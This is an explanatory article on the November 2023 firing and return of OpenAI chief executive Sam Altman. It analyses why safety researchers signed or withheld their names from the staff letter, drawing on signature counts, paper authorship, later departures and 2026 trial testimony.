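# Why OpenAI safety researchers signed the November 2023 staff letter backing Sam Altman

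## The firing, the staff letter and Altman's return

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Monday night, about 97% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back. The signers warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his firing.

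Many of the signers worked on AI safety, which involves understanding how AI systems could cause serious harm and preventing it. Their signatures need explaining because the board they wanted removed existed to put safety and public benefit ahead of the company's commercial interests. They may have wanted to keep the company and its safety work intact, or trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors. They also stood to lose a lot of money, and some may have felt they could not refuse. One person could have had several of these motives, which makes them hard to separate.

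### How a nonprofit came to control a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 after considering two alternatives, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. They saw no feasible way to get a government project started, and they ruled out an ordinary startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. They set out to raise $1 billion for the nonprofit. Four years later, they had learned that even that much would not go far in training large AI models, and they turned to private investors.

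To take that money, they set up what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit (100 times the investment for first-round investors), and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The company owed its primary fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act in someone else's interest) to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, rather than to the firm and its shareholders as is usual. The Charter set out principles for pursuing OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do tasks better than most people, benefits all of humanity.

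All investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake, and OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the documents. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, with no payout to investors if necessary, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

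If OpenAI kept up this practice, the people who signed the staff letter had already agreed in writing that they might one day lose their equity for the sake of the mission. It is less clear how much they had this in mind in 2023. The company grew from around 100 employees in March 2019 to about 770 in November 2023, so most of them had joined after the change, many when the company already had a famous product. Platformer judged that ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit "an afterthought in the minds of its 700-plus employees". That is a journalist's interpretation and isn't based on a survey, but it fits the events of the next few days well enough.

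(The structure has since changed. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the arrangement announced in October 2025: the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects.)

On the morning of the firing, the board had six members. Three were employees: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders who held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had lost some of its business experience in March, when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left. Firing Altman took four votes,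 which came from the three outsiders and Sutskever.

### The safety teams in November 2023

Several groups did safety work at OpenAI. The most prominent was the superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team the goal of solving it within four years for systems much smarter than humans. Existing methods depend on people checking what a model does, which they could not do for such systems. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Some of the team's researchers came from an earlier alignment team and others from elsewhere in the company.

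A second team, Preparedness, was only weeks old. OpenAI had announced it in October, under Aleksander Mądry, to track and forecast catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. These risks initially included personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team was also to write a policy on the protections needed at each level of risk.

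Other employees worked on the models already in use. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023), a paper for a US Senate forum, mentions work on bias, misuse, security and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults. OpenAI also had policy and governance staff. "Safety staff" here means everyone whose main work was the risks of AI, whatever their team.

### From Friday to Monday

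The board said in one sentence that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work (OpenAI, 2023), but it gave no example. Toner and Sutskever gave fuller accounts in court in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but the staff had no such account that weekend.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but said that he would stay on as an employee. Within hours he wrote to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit," in a note that Fortune (2023) printed. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed reports from that night of three more departures: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor, a researcher at OpenAI for seven years; and Mądry. The leaders of OpenAI's safety teams had thus split on the first day, as Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and Mądry, the head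 of Preparedness, had quit over the removal.

OpenAI's leaders gave several explanations over the weekend. At an all-hands meeting, Sutskever defended the firing as necessary for OpenAI to build AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and some employees took him to mean that the company had been moving too fast. Then Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". He blamed a breakdown in communication. By Monday Emmett Shear, the newest chief executive, had also denied that the board fired Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. PBS noted that the directors refused to give specific reasons.

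Safety staff inclined to back the board on safety grounds had only one ambiguous remark from Sutskever to support them, and two executives had contradicted its natural reading. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview the next month, available in Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, Toner did not revive that reading and maintained that the issue had been trust.

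Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating their return, while the company's executives pressed the directors to step down. Altman went back to the headquarters for talks on Sunday, but that night the board turned him down. It replaced Murati, who had held the post for about two days, with Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear promised an independent investigation and a report within 30 days, and admitted that the removal "has been handled very badly", according to CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*.

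Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, acted within hours. Late on Sunday it announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group there. It also committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a *Financial Times* report reprinted in The Irish Times. This made a mass resignation far easier to threaten, because nobody would have to look for work and whole teams could in principle move together. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers. Staying at OpenAI carried a financial risk too, because the crisis had put a pending sale of employees' shares in doubt.

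### What the letter said

The technology journalist Kara Swisher posted the staff letter on Monday 20 November. It is short, and it addresses the directors throughout as "you".

The letter's first complaint is about how the board acted. The signatories wrote that the "process" by which the directors removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company" (Silicon Republic, 2023) and shown that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". An employee could sign this without holding any view on whether Altman had been honest. The next passage addresses more directly whether the firing was justified. Fung, reporting for CNN, summarised it as a charge that the board had not supplied sufficient evidence for its claim about Altman's candour and had been "negotiating in bad faith" with the executives.

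The signers then wrote that over the weekend the leadership team had proposed that the directors resign in favour of "a qualified board", calling this "the most stabilizing path forward". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduced this passage at length. According to the signers, the directors responded by replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company".

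The signers next wrote that the directors had told the company's executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission," the most damaging claim in the letter (the text is in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). Toner has confirmed the core of this but disputed what it implied. In her account, a lawyer for OpenAI warned that the firing could bring the company down, which would put the directors in breach of their duties. She took this for an intimidation tactic and answered, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." She said she meant that the mission did not by definition require OpenAI to continue existing.

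That reading of the 2019 documents is hard to fault. OpenAI had publicly offered to merge itself out of existence, with nothing for its investors, so it was plainly not meant to survive in all circumstances. But most of the 770 signatories did not hear the exchange themselves. They got a version that turned one director's retort to a lawyer into something the whole board had "informed" the executives of, and that left out the lawyer. A safety researcher could take the sentence as proof either that the directors were reckless or that they took the Charter literally, but the letter gives only the first interpretation.

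Next the signers said they were unable to work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and that Microsoft had assured them of positions there for everyone. "May choose" commits nobody to resigning, but the final sentence is much firmer: "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) and most other outlets reported a threat to quit, which is a fair description of the whole letter. Still, a hesitant employee could sign and tell themselves that they had only reserved the option to leave.

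The signers also made it a condition that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Hurd was a former Republican congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board. The signers did not ask for any change to the nonprofit's control of the company or to the Charter.

Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever posted that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He was still a director, so the letter's demand that the board resign applied to him too.

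### How many signed

The number rose all day, and news stories froze it at different moments.

| Time on 20 November | Signatures | Total staff given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 505 | 700 | Swisher, in Engadget |
| Not stated | 599 | 770 | Silicon Republic, from a published copy |
| By 2:33 pm Eastern (11:33 am in San Francisco) | More than 700 | About 770 | Engadget |
| Mid-afternoon | Over 95% | Not stated | Platformer |
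| End of the day | 747 | 770 | The Irish Times |

The reported shares differ partly because reports used different totals for OpenAI's staff. Swisher's 505 signatures are 72% of the 700 employees she assumed, but 66% of the 770 that later reports settled on. Silicon Republic, writing a day later, probably counted names on a fuller copy of the letter than the one behind Swisher's figure. Final totals of 745 and 747 both circulate. Either is about 97% of 770, which leaves 23 to 25 people who had not signed. The speed of signing is more informative than the exact total. Roughly 200 people signed between the first reports and midday in San Francisco, when anyone still deciding could already see that a large majority had signed.

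### The return

The directors had still not given way on Monday night. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the *Financial Times* that they were prepared to find out whether the staff would really leave. Investors were looking into legal action. Anna Makanju, a vice president, told employees in a memo that "intense discussions" would resume in the morning.

The talks ended late on Tuesday 21 November, already Wednesday on the East Coast, with an agreement in principle. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported it within hours. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. The signers had got most of what they asked for, but they had wanted every director to leave, and D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the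 board. Shear, whose appointment had lasted about two days, said the outcome "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

At the end of the month Altman and Taylor each wrote to the staff. Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board, and a committee of directors would oversee an independent review. Mądry, Pachocki and Sidor had rejoined. "We didn't lose a single employee," Altman wrote, so nobody found out how many of the signers would have left. He wrote that Microsoft had been ready to take everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", so he at least saw the move as a fallback. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

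## Which safety researchers signed and which did not

About 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the staff letter, but the public copies suggest that researchers on the superalignment team, and colleagues who worked closely with them, were missing more often than other employees. It is hard to say how much more often, because the fullest public copy dates from before the signing ended.

That copy, which The New York Times obtained, has 702 names, as Gizmodo noted when Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024. That is 91% of the 770 employees, so 68 are not on it. Earlier copies with 505 and 667 names also became public, and comparing them shows roughly when a name was added.

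### Counting the authors of two papers

No public list shows who was on the safety teams that November, so the simplest check is to compare the names on a safety paper with those on the letter.

One such paper, a May 2023 study of automated interpretability, used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2, respond to, so that people would not have to inspect each neuron themselves. Nick Cammarata, one of the ten people who wrote it, had left OpenAI about eight weeks before the letter. Five of the other nine were among the 702 who signed: Steven Bills, Gabriel Goh, Dan Mossing, Henk Tillman and Sutskever. Leike, Leo Gao, William Saunders and Jeffrey Wu were not among them. So 56% of the nine had signed, compared with 91% of the company.

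Suppose each of the nine decided independently, with the same chance of signing as the average employee (702/770, or about 0.912). There are 126 ways to choose four people from nine, so the chance that exactly four would not sign is 126 × 0.088⁴ × 0.912⁵, or 0.48%. The chance that four or more would not sign is about 0.5%, or 1 in 190. The gap was wider earlier in the day. Only Goh and Sutskever, of the nine, were among the first 505 names, when two-thirds of the company had signed.

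The superalignment team's paper, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", came out in December 2023, a few weeks after the letter. The researchers trained a stronger model on the answers of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. Five of its twelve authors (Leopold Aschenbrenner, Collin Burns, Gao, Leike and Wu) were missing from the 702 names, so at most seven, or 58%, had signed. On the same assumptions, five or more of twelve people would be missing about 0.25% of the time. This adds less than it seems to, because Gao, Leike and Wu were already missing in the first count and only Burns and Aschenbrenner are new.

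| Researcher | Interpretability paper | Weak-to-strong paper | Place on the public copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Among the first 505 |
| Gabriel Goh | Yes | No | Among the first 505 |
| Pavel Izmailov | No | Yes | Among the first 505 |
| Dan Mossing | Yes | No | Between 506 and 702 |
| Henk Tillman | Yes | No | Between 506 and 702 |
| Steven Bills | Yes | No | Between 668 and 702 |
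| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | No | Yes | Between 668 and 702 |
| Jan Leike | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| Leo Gao | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| Jeffrey Wu | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| William Saunders | Yes | No | Missing |
| Collin Burns | No | Yes | Missing |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | No | Yes | Missing |

(The table leaves out four authors of the second paper. The figure of seven signers assumes that all four signed.)

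### How far to trust the count

The 0.5% figure overstates the evidence. The interpretability paper came up because somebody reading the letter happened to know it, looked for its authors and was surprised at how few had signed. Anyone who checks enough groups will find an odd one. OpenAI's 770 employees would make about 85 groups of nine, and if everyone had decided independently, there would be a 36% chance that at least one of those groups had four or more people missing. That correction is probably too harsh, though, because it was natural to wonder that Monday whether alignment researchers felt differently about the firing, and an alignment paper was a sensible place to look.

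The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Gao, Saunders and Wu worked together on alignment, and Leike was the company's head of alignment. If the four discussed whether to sign and reached a common view, or if the others followed Leike, their absences reflect something closer to one decision than four. The average employee had a 9% chance of being missing from that copy, so one such decision would not be remarkable.

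The Irish Times gave a final total of 747 signatures and Gizmodo gave 738, so between 36 and 45 of the 68 people missing from the copy, more than half, signed after it was made. If Gao, Saunders and Wu were among them, Leike would be the only one of the nine who never signed. At a signing rate of 97%, a group of nine would be missing at least one signature about 24% of the time, so a single absence would need no explanation. If none of the three signed later, the gap would be more striking than it was at 702 names.

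The order of the names is even weaker evidence. By one account, the shared Google document with the signatures crashed, and adding names became slow and cumbersome. Bills and Kirchner are among the last 35 names on the public copy, which could mean they hesitated for hours or waited in a queue.

Later departures give some reason to think that not all of the missing names were accidental. By autumn 2024, at least 19 of the 68 non-signers had left OpenAI (28%), compared with at least 37 of the 702 signers (5%). Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, which used employment data from Live Data Technologies, reported that 41 signers had left, or about 6%. If the non-signers had simply been travelling or asleep, they should have left at about the same rate as the signers. More than half of the 19 had worked on the superalignment team or closely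 with it. But some of the difference could be because not signing soured people's relations with the company, so the departures cannot show what anyone thought on the day.

### The wider safety staff

Besides the six missing authors from the two papers, five other people on or close to the superalignment team were missing from the 702 names, making eleven in total. The five were Yuri Burda, Jonathan Uesato, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe worked on governance and policy.

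The total number of safety researchers at OpenAI is less clear. Kokotajlo later estimated that about 30 people there had worked on long-term AI safety, according to Sherwood News. Eleven of 30 is 37%, roughly four times the 9% of all staff who didn't sign. But 30 is a round number he recalled the following summer, and nobody has matched it to a list of names. A broader definition of safety work lowers the share. Steven Adler, who held several safety jobs at the company, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that 60 or 70 people attended a safety off-site perhaps halfway through his time there. Eleven would be about 17% of a group that size. Eleven is also a minimum, since all of them except Gao were noticed through a tally of people who later left, which could easily have missed safety researchers who didn't sign and stayed.

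Many safety researchers signed. John Schulman, a co-founder whom Fortune (2024) counted among the company's AGI safety researchers, had signed by the time the letter had 667 names. Ryan Lowe and Todor Markov were among the first 505 signers, as was Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy. Rosie Campbell, who led tests for dangerous capabilities with Adler, also signed.

Fortune's article provides another rough check because it covered departures without regard to who had signed the letter. It named ten safety researchers who had left by August 2024. Five were among the 702 signatories (Bills, Kirchner, Markov, Schulman and Sutskever) and five were not (Burda, Burns, Leike, Uesato and Wu). People who leave a company are more likely to have been unhappy there, so this even split probably understates the share of the whole group that signed. It does rule out the simplest account, that the safety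 researchers who later left were the ones who had refused to sign.

All of these counts mostly cover alignment researchers. They provide very little information about the staff who worked on misuse and security, or about the Preparedness team, whose head, Mądry, had already quit over Altman's removal. If those employees signed at the company's usual rate, most of OpenAI's safety staff signed, and the exception was a fairly small group of researchers who worked on controlling future systems.

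### Who is known not to have signed

For most of the eleven, the only evidence that they didn't sign is that their names are missing from an unfinished list. Aschenbrenner, who had been on the superalignment team from its start, has confirmed it himself. He told Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 podcast interview, that he didn't sign "despite pressure to do so", and that he thought the two most senior people who hadn't signed were Leike and Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, and he and the company disagree about why.

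Fast Company Middle East also reported that Leike's name was not among the signatures. Karpathy, one of the two most prominent non-signers, was a co-founder and research scientist but not safety staff. Others missing from the 702 names worked in recruiting, marketing and finance.

Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that he was one of "like eight people or something" who didn't sign, and Aschenbrenner replied, "Not that many people." He may have been agreeing that the number was small or saying that it was smaller than eight. Either way, eight is hard to reconcile with the Irish Times' figure, which leaves 23 people who never signed, or Gizmodo's, which leaves 32. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* called Aschenbrenner "one of very few", which fits any of these numbers.

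The two of them may have meant only people who deliberately refused to sign. The 23 to 32 missing signatures also include anyone who was on leave, ill or unreachable that day. Eight deliberate refusals among them is plausible, but an interviewer gave that figure offhand, so it is too unreliable to support any conclusion.

This is roughly where the evidence stands for the people whose positions matter most:

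| Person | Work at OpenAI | Did they sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | No, by his own account |
| Jan Leike | Co-led superalignment | No, according to Aschenbrenner and press reports |
| Andrej Karpathy | Co-founder, research | No, according to Aschenbrenner |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | Not by 702 names; unknown after that |
| William Saunders | Superalignment | Not by 702 names; unknown after that |
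| Burda, Burns, Gao, O'Keefe, Uesato, Wainwright, Wu | Superalignment and related policy work | Not by 702 names; unknown after that |
| Steven Adler | Governance, dangerous-capability tests | Unknown |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led superalignment, director | Yes |
| Rosie Campbell | Dangerous-capability tests | Yes |

Kokotajlo and Saunders both left in the first months of 2024, and Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. They may well have refused to sign the November letter, but neither their departures nor Kokotajlo's statement establishes that. People who signed also left later, including Schulman and Bills, who both went to Anthropic, a rival company.

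### Non-signers who wanted the board to go

Leike, the most senior safety researcher who did not sign the letter, agreed with its main demand. On the Monday it circulated, he posted publicly that the board should resign. Gao, whose name was also missing, liked the post, though a like is weak evidence of someone's opinion.

Fast Company Middle East took Leike's missing signature as a sign that his problems with Altman predated the firing. That may be true, but the missing signature doesn't prove it. Leike did call for the board to resign, and he could have done so while distrusting Altman if he thought the directors had handled the firing so badly that they had to leave. He could also have had no quarrel with Altman and agreed with nearly all of the letter, but objected to its threat of a move to Microsoft.

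By Monday morning, Aschenbrenner thought it was "probably appropriate" for the directors to resign, because they had lost too much of the employees' trust. But he objected to the text of the letter because he thought it failed to call for an independent board, which he considered a basic part of corporate governance.

Aschenbrenner's objection makes sense if he wanted a board with a clear majority from outside the company, although he didn't put it in those terms. The signers asked for two new "lead independent directors", but they didn't specify how large the new board should be or how many of its members should be independent. They also wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated, without saying whether that included their seats as directors. If it did, the new board could have consisted of the two independent directors, the chief executive and the company's president. That would have been no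 more independent than the old board, half of whose members were employees.

Leike and Aschenbrenner did not sign, but that cannot be taken as support for keeping the directors. There is no statement from most of the others who did not sign.

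## The view that they signed to keep OpenAI and its safety work together

An OpenAI employee could distrust Altman and want the company to put safety first, yet still sign the letter if she believed that OpenAI would break up without him and that its researchers would end up somewhere worse. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave roughly this explanation under oath in May 2026. She belonged to one of the company's two long-term safety teams, the one that tried to prepare the world for AI more capable than people.

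Campbell testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a federal trial in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company and its leaders for abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury that she signed only because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up working at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less devoted to safety. At the time, she understood his return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

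She had reservations about the board changes that came with his return. Two of the outside directors left, and Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reported her concern that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". She was describing a choice between two bad options, and the one she picked left the board with less expertise in safety, the subject she cared about most.

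### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever signed three days after voting to fire Altman. According to Fortune, he testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, Hemmadi (2026) quoted him on why he backed Altman's return: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

Sutskever did not say he had been wrong about Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he described Altman's behavior as "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. But his estimate of what the firing would do to OpenAI seems to have changed over the weekend. He testified that he had stayed off the internet for most of those days and did not know at first that Microsoft was proposing to absorb the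 staff. In an October 2025 deposition, he had said he never expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

The lawyers at that deposition asked Sutskever about Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. (He remembered OpenAI's executives giving the warning that provoked her remark, while Toner remembered a lawyer giving it.) Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that for him the answer at that point was "definitely" no. He and Toner therefore agreed that such circumstances could exist but disagreed about whether they did in November 2023.

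Press accounts of Sutskever's trial testimony differ on what he called a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* applied the phrase to his call for Altman's return, while Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, connected it, along with the words "I didn't want it to be destroyed", to the firing. He may well have feared for the company both times, first because of Altman and then because of Altman's absence. The context of the longer quotation is more certain, since Calcalist, Observer and Hemmadi all tie it to the reversal.

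### How much the testimony can bear

An oath makes it risky to lie outright, but it does much less to correct memories that people have had two and a half years to reshape into a reasonable account. Lawyers also decide which parts of those memories come out in court.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell to show that OpenAI had drifted from its mission. Her signature on a letter demanding Altman's return seemed to undercut that testimony, but the reason she gave for signing mostly resolves the conflict. OpenAI's lawyers also had a reason to raise the letter, because it showed that one of the company's critics had wanted Altman back. Business Insider did not report which side asked her about it. Campbell had no part in the negotiations, so her testimony is good evidence of what one safety employee believed but poor evidence of how close OpenAI came to collapse.

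Sutskever knew far more, but he also had more at stake. Reuters put his holding in OpenAI at about $7 billion at the time of the trial. Wanting to save the company is also a more flattering explanation of his reversal than panic or giving way to angry colleagues. But what he did at the time fits his later account. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported his post on the day of the letter, in which he expressed regret and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company.

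Murati also testified that she had feared a collapse, saying "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She was not safety staff and she wanted Altman to stay, so her motives for signing are weak evidence of the safety researchers' motives. But her testimony does suggest that the fear was common among people with very different opinions of the firing.

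Of the more than 700 people who signed, only two with a background in safety have given this reason under oath. Their testimony is not enough to show why the others signed. The reasoning itself can still be tested by asking what a safety researcher would have had to believe for it to make sense.

### Three ways the week could have ended

On Monday morning there were broadly three possibilities.

| Outcome | Why safety staff might want it | Why they might fear it |
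|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | The safety teams keep their colleagues, their access to the models and the company's promise of computing power; the nonprofit and the Charter remain | The directors who challenged him leave, and a later board may hesitate to fire a chief executive |
| Staff move to Microsoft | Most colleagues stay together, with plenty of money and computing power | No Charter and no nonprofit board stands above the work |
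| A smaller OpenAI continues under the board | The board keeps control of the models and shows that it can remove a chief executive | Leading researchers go elsewhere, and the safety teams lose influence over the most advanced AI |

In the explanation Business Insider reported, Campbell compares the first outcome with the second. Someone who cares only about safety also needs to consider the third, because a signature that helps Altman return makes the board less likely to survive.

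A little algebra shows how much depends on that. Let A, M and B be how good each outcome is for safety: Altman's return, the move to Microsoft and the smaller OpenAI under the board. Suppose that signing raises the chance of Altman's return by p and lowers the chance of the board's survival by q. The three chances have to add up to one, so the chance of the Microsoft move changes by q − p. Signing is then the better choice for safety if

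p × (A − M) > q × (B − M).

Take a researcher who scores Altman's return at 60 out of 100 and the Microsoft move at 20. If she thinks the smaller OpenAI would be a shell worth only 30, the condition becomes 40p > 10q. She should sign as long as more than a quarter of the chance that her signature takes from the board goes to Altman's return, with the rest going to Microsoft. If she scores the smaller OpenAI at 80, she needs 40p > 60q. Then p has to be larger than q, which means that her signature must make the move to Microsoft less likely. (The scores are invented, but the same holds for anyone who prefers the board's survival to Altman's return and ranks Microsoft last.)

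There were decent reasons to rate the smaller OpenAI low. Pachocki and Sidor had already quit, and SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, counted them among the key leaders on GPT-4 and its successor. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told Kara Swisher that his company was "below them, above them, around them". He explained at the trial that he meant the computing underneath OpenAI's models, the products built on top and the interfaces customers use to reach them (Field and Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). He was reassuring customers that everything would not crumble if OpenAI disappeared. A safety researcher could take the remark as a warning that Microsoft would carry on whatever the board did, and that she would only lose her influence over the result by staying behind.

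There is some evidence to support Campbell's low opinion of Microsoft. Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through OpenAI's safety review. If those complaints are accurate, Campbell's fear had a basis in how Microsoft had treated OpenAI's models. Nobody has reported that she had the complaints in mind when she signed.

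The best case for the third outcome involved a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. The directors discussed this over the weekend, along with whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might run OpenAI. Toner testified that she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto. A researcher who trusted Anthropic on safety might have preferred this to anything in the table. Sutskever did not want it, though, and the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The letter doesn't mention the idea, and probably few signers could have given it much weight.

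Altman's return kept the safety teams together only temporarily. OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams in 2024, and Campbell testified that about half of her own team left the company rather than take other jobs there. She could not have known this when she signed, so it casts less doubt on her honesty than on the result of her choice. But it does suggest that she and others overestimated the benefits of Altman's return.

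### Threatening the move they feared

Campbell feared that OpenAI's staff would go to Microsoft, yet she signed a letter in which they threatened to go there "imminently". This is the main difficulty with her explanation. The board could plausibly have carried on with a new chief executive if most of the staff had stayed. Each signature made that less plausible, so the letter did much to leave only two possible outcomes, the board's resignation or a move to Microsoft. If the directors had then refused to resign, the signers who most wanted to keep safety work out of Microsoft would have helped to move it there.

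One answer is that people often threaten things they hope to avoid. A union threatens a strike that would cost its members their wages because it expects the employer to settle first. A safety researcher could likewise sign if she was confident that the directors would give in. But on Monday morning she had limited reason to be confident, because the directors had refused the night before to bring Altman back. Signing looks safer in hindsight than it was, because the threat worked.

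The better answer is that OpenAI was already in danger of breaking up before the letter. By then, Microsoft had made its offer and the first employees had resigned. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the staff had publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman on Saturday night. On Monday, one employee publicly put the number of signers at about 650, and another later put it at 730 (The Decoder, 2023). To someone reading those posts, the exodus must have looked settled, and one more name could hardly change whether it happened.

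This explanation works better for the people who signed late than for those who signed early. Bills and Kirchner could reasonably say that they could not change the outcome, unless they had tried to sign earlier and been delayed in the queue. Goh, Izmailov and Lowe signed early, and signatures like theirs helped make the exodus look settled to everyone else. They can still cite Microsoft's offer and the weekend's resignations, but not the hundreds of signatures that came after their own.

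The argument that one signature made no difference doesn't apply to Sutskever, because his public change of side weakened the board in a way that no other signature could. His own explanation depends on his choice having mattered, since he said that the company would have been destroyed if he had not acted. He may have exaggerated his importance, because the other three directors could still outvote him.

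By Monday, it seemed clear that many employees would not work under the existing board, but where they would go was still open. Nadella said that he would not oppose Altman's reinstatement and that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft, according to The Irish Times. Makanju's memo that night came too late to influence most signers, but it shows that the talks had continued despite the threat.

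A safety researcher who wanted OpenAI to survive but dreaded the move to Microsoft could have pushed for a new board without signing, by publicly calling for the directors to resign, as Leike did. That would have put less pressure on the board, perhaps too little if everyone had done it, but it would not have added to the staff's threat to leave.

### Whether they would really have gone

Some employees later said that the threat was a bluff. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider's December 2023 interviews with several current and former staff. One current employee claimed that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the major companies. Microsoft had promised to match everyone's pay, but the promise was verbal and not binding. Moving would also have put the employees' equity at risk.

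These accounts are believable but weak evidence. They come from a few anonymous employees who spoke after Altman's return, when nobody had to carry out the threat to resign and they could safely say they had never meant it. One person's view also can't establish what 770 colleagues wanted.

Microsoft acted as though OpenAI's staff might join it. According to The Decoder, Nadella said in November that Microsoft was already bringing OpenAI employees on board, though he did not explain what that involved. At the trial he testified that the company had made contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff. He also recalled that what "started off as, essentially, a bunch of people leaving" soon turned into talk of creating a new company, which worried him because it would have been a competitor. Other employers also wanted to hire OpenAI's staff, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for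 AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described Nadella and Marc Benioff of Salesforce as leading the pursuit.

So the staff could have been bluffing about joining Microsoft but serious about leaving OpenAI. That possibility supports Sutskever's explanation more than Campbell's. Sutskever feared that OpenAI would be destroyed, which could have happened if its researchers had scattered among half a dozen companies or followed Altman to a new one. Campbell's fear was specifically about a move to Microsoft, which may have been the destination her colleagues liked least. A new company under Altman with no Charter might have been just as bad for safety, but that is not the argument she gave the jury.

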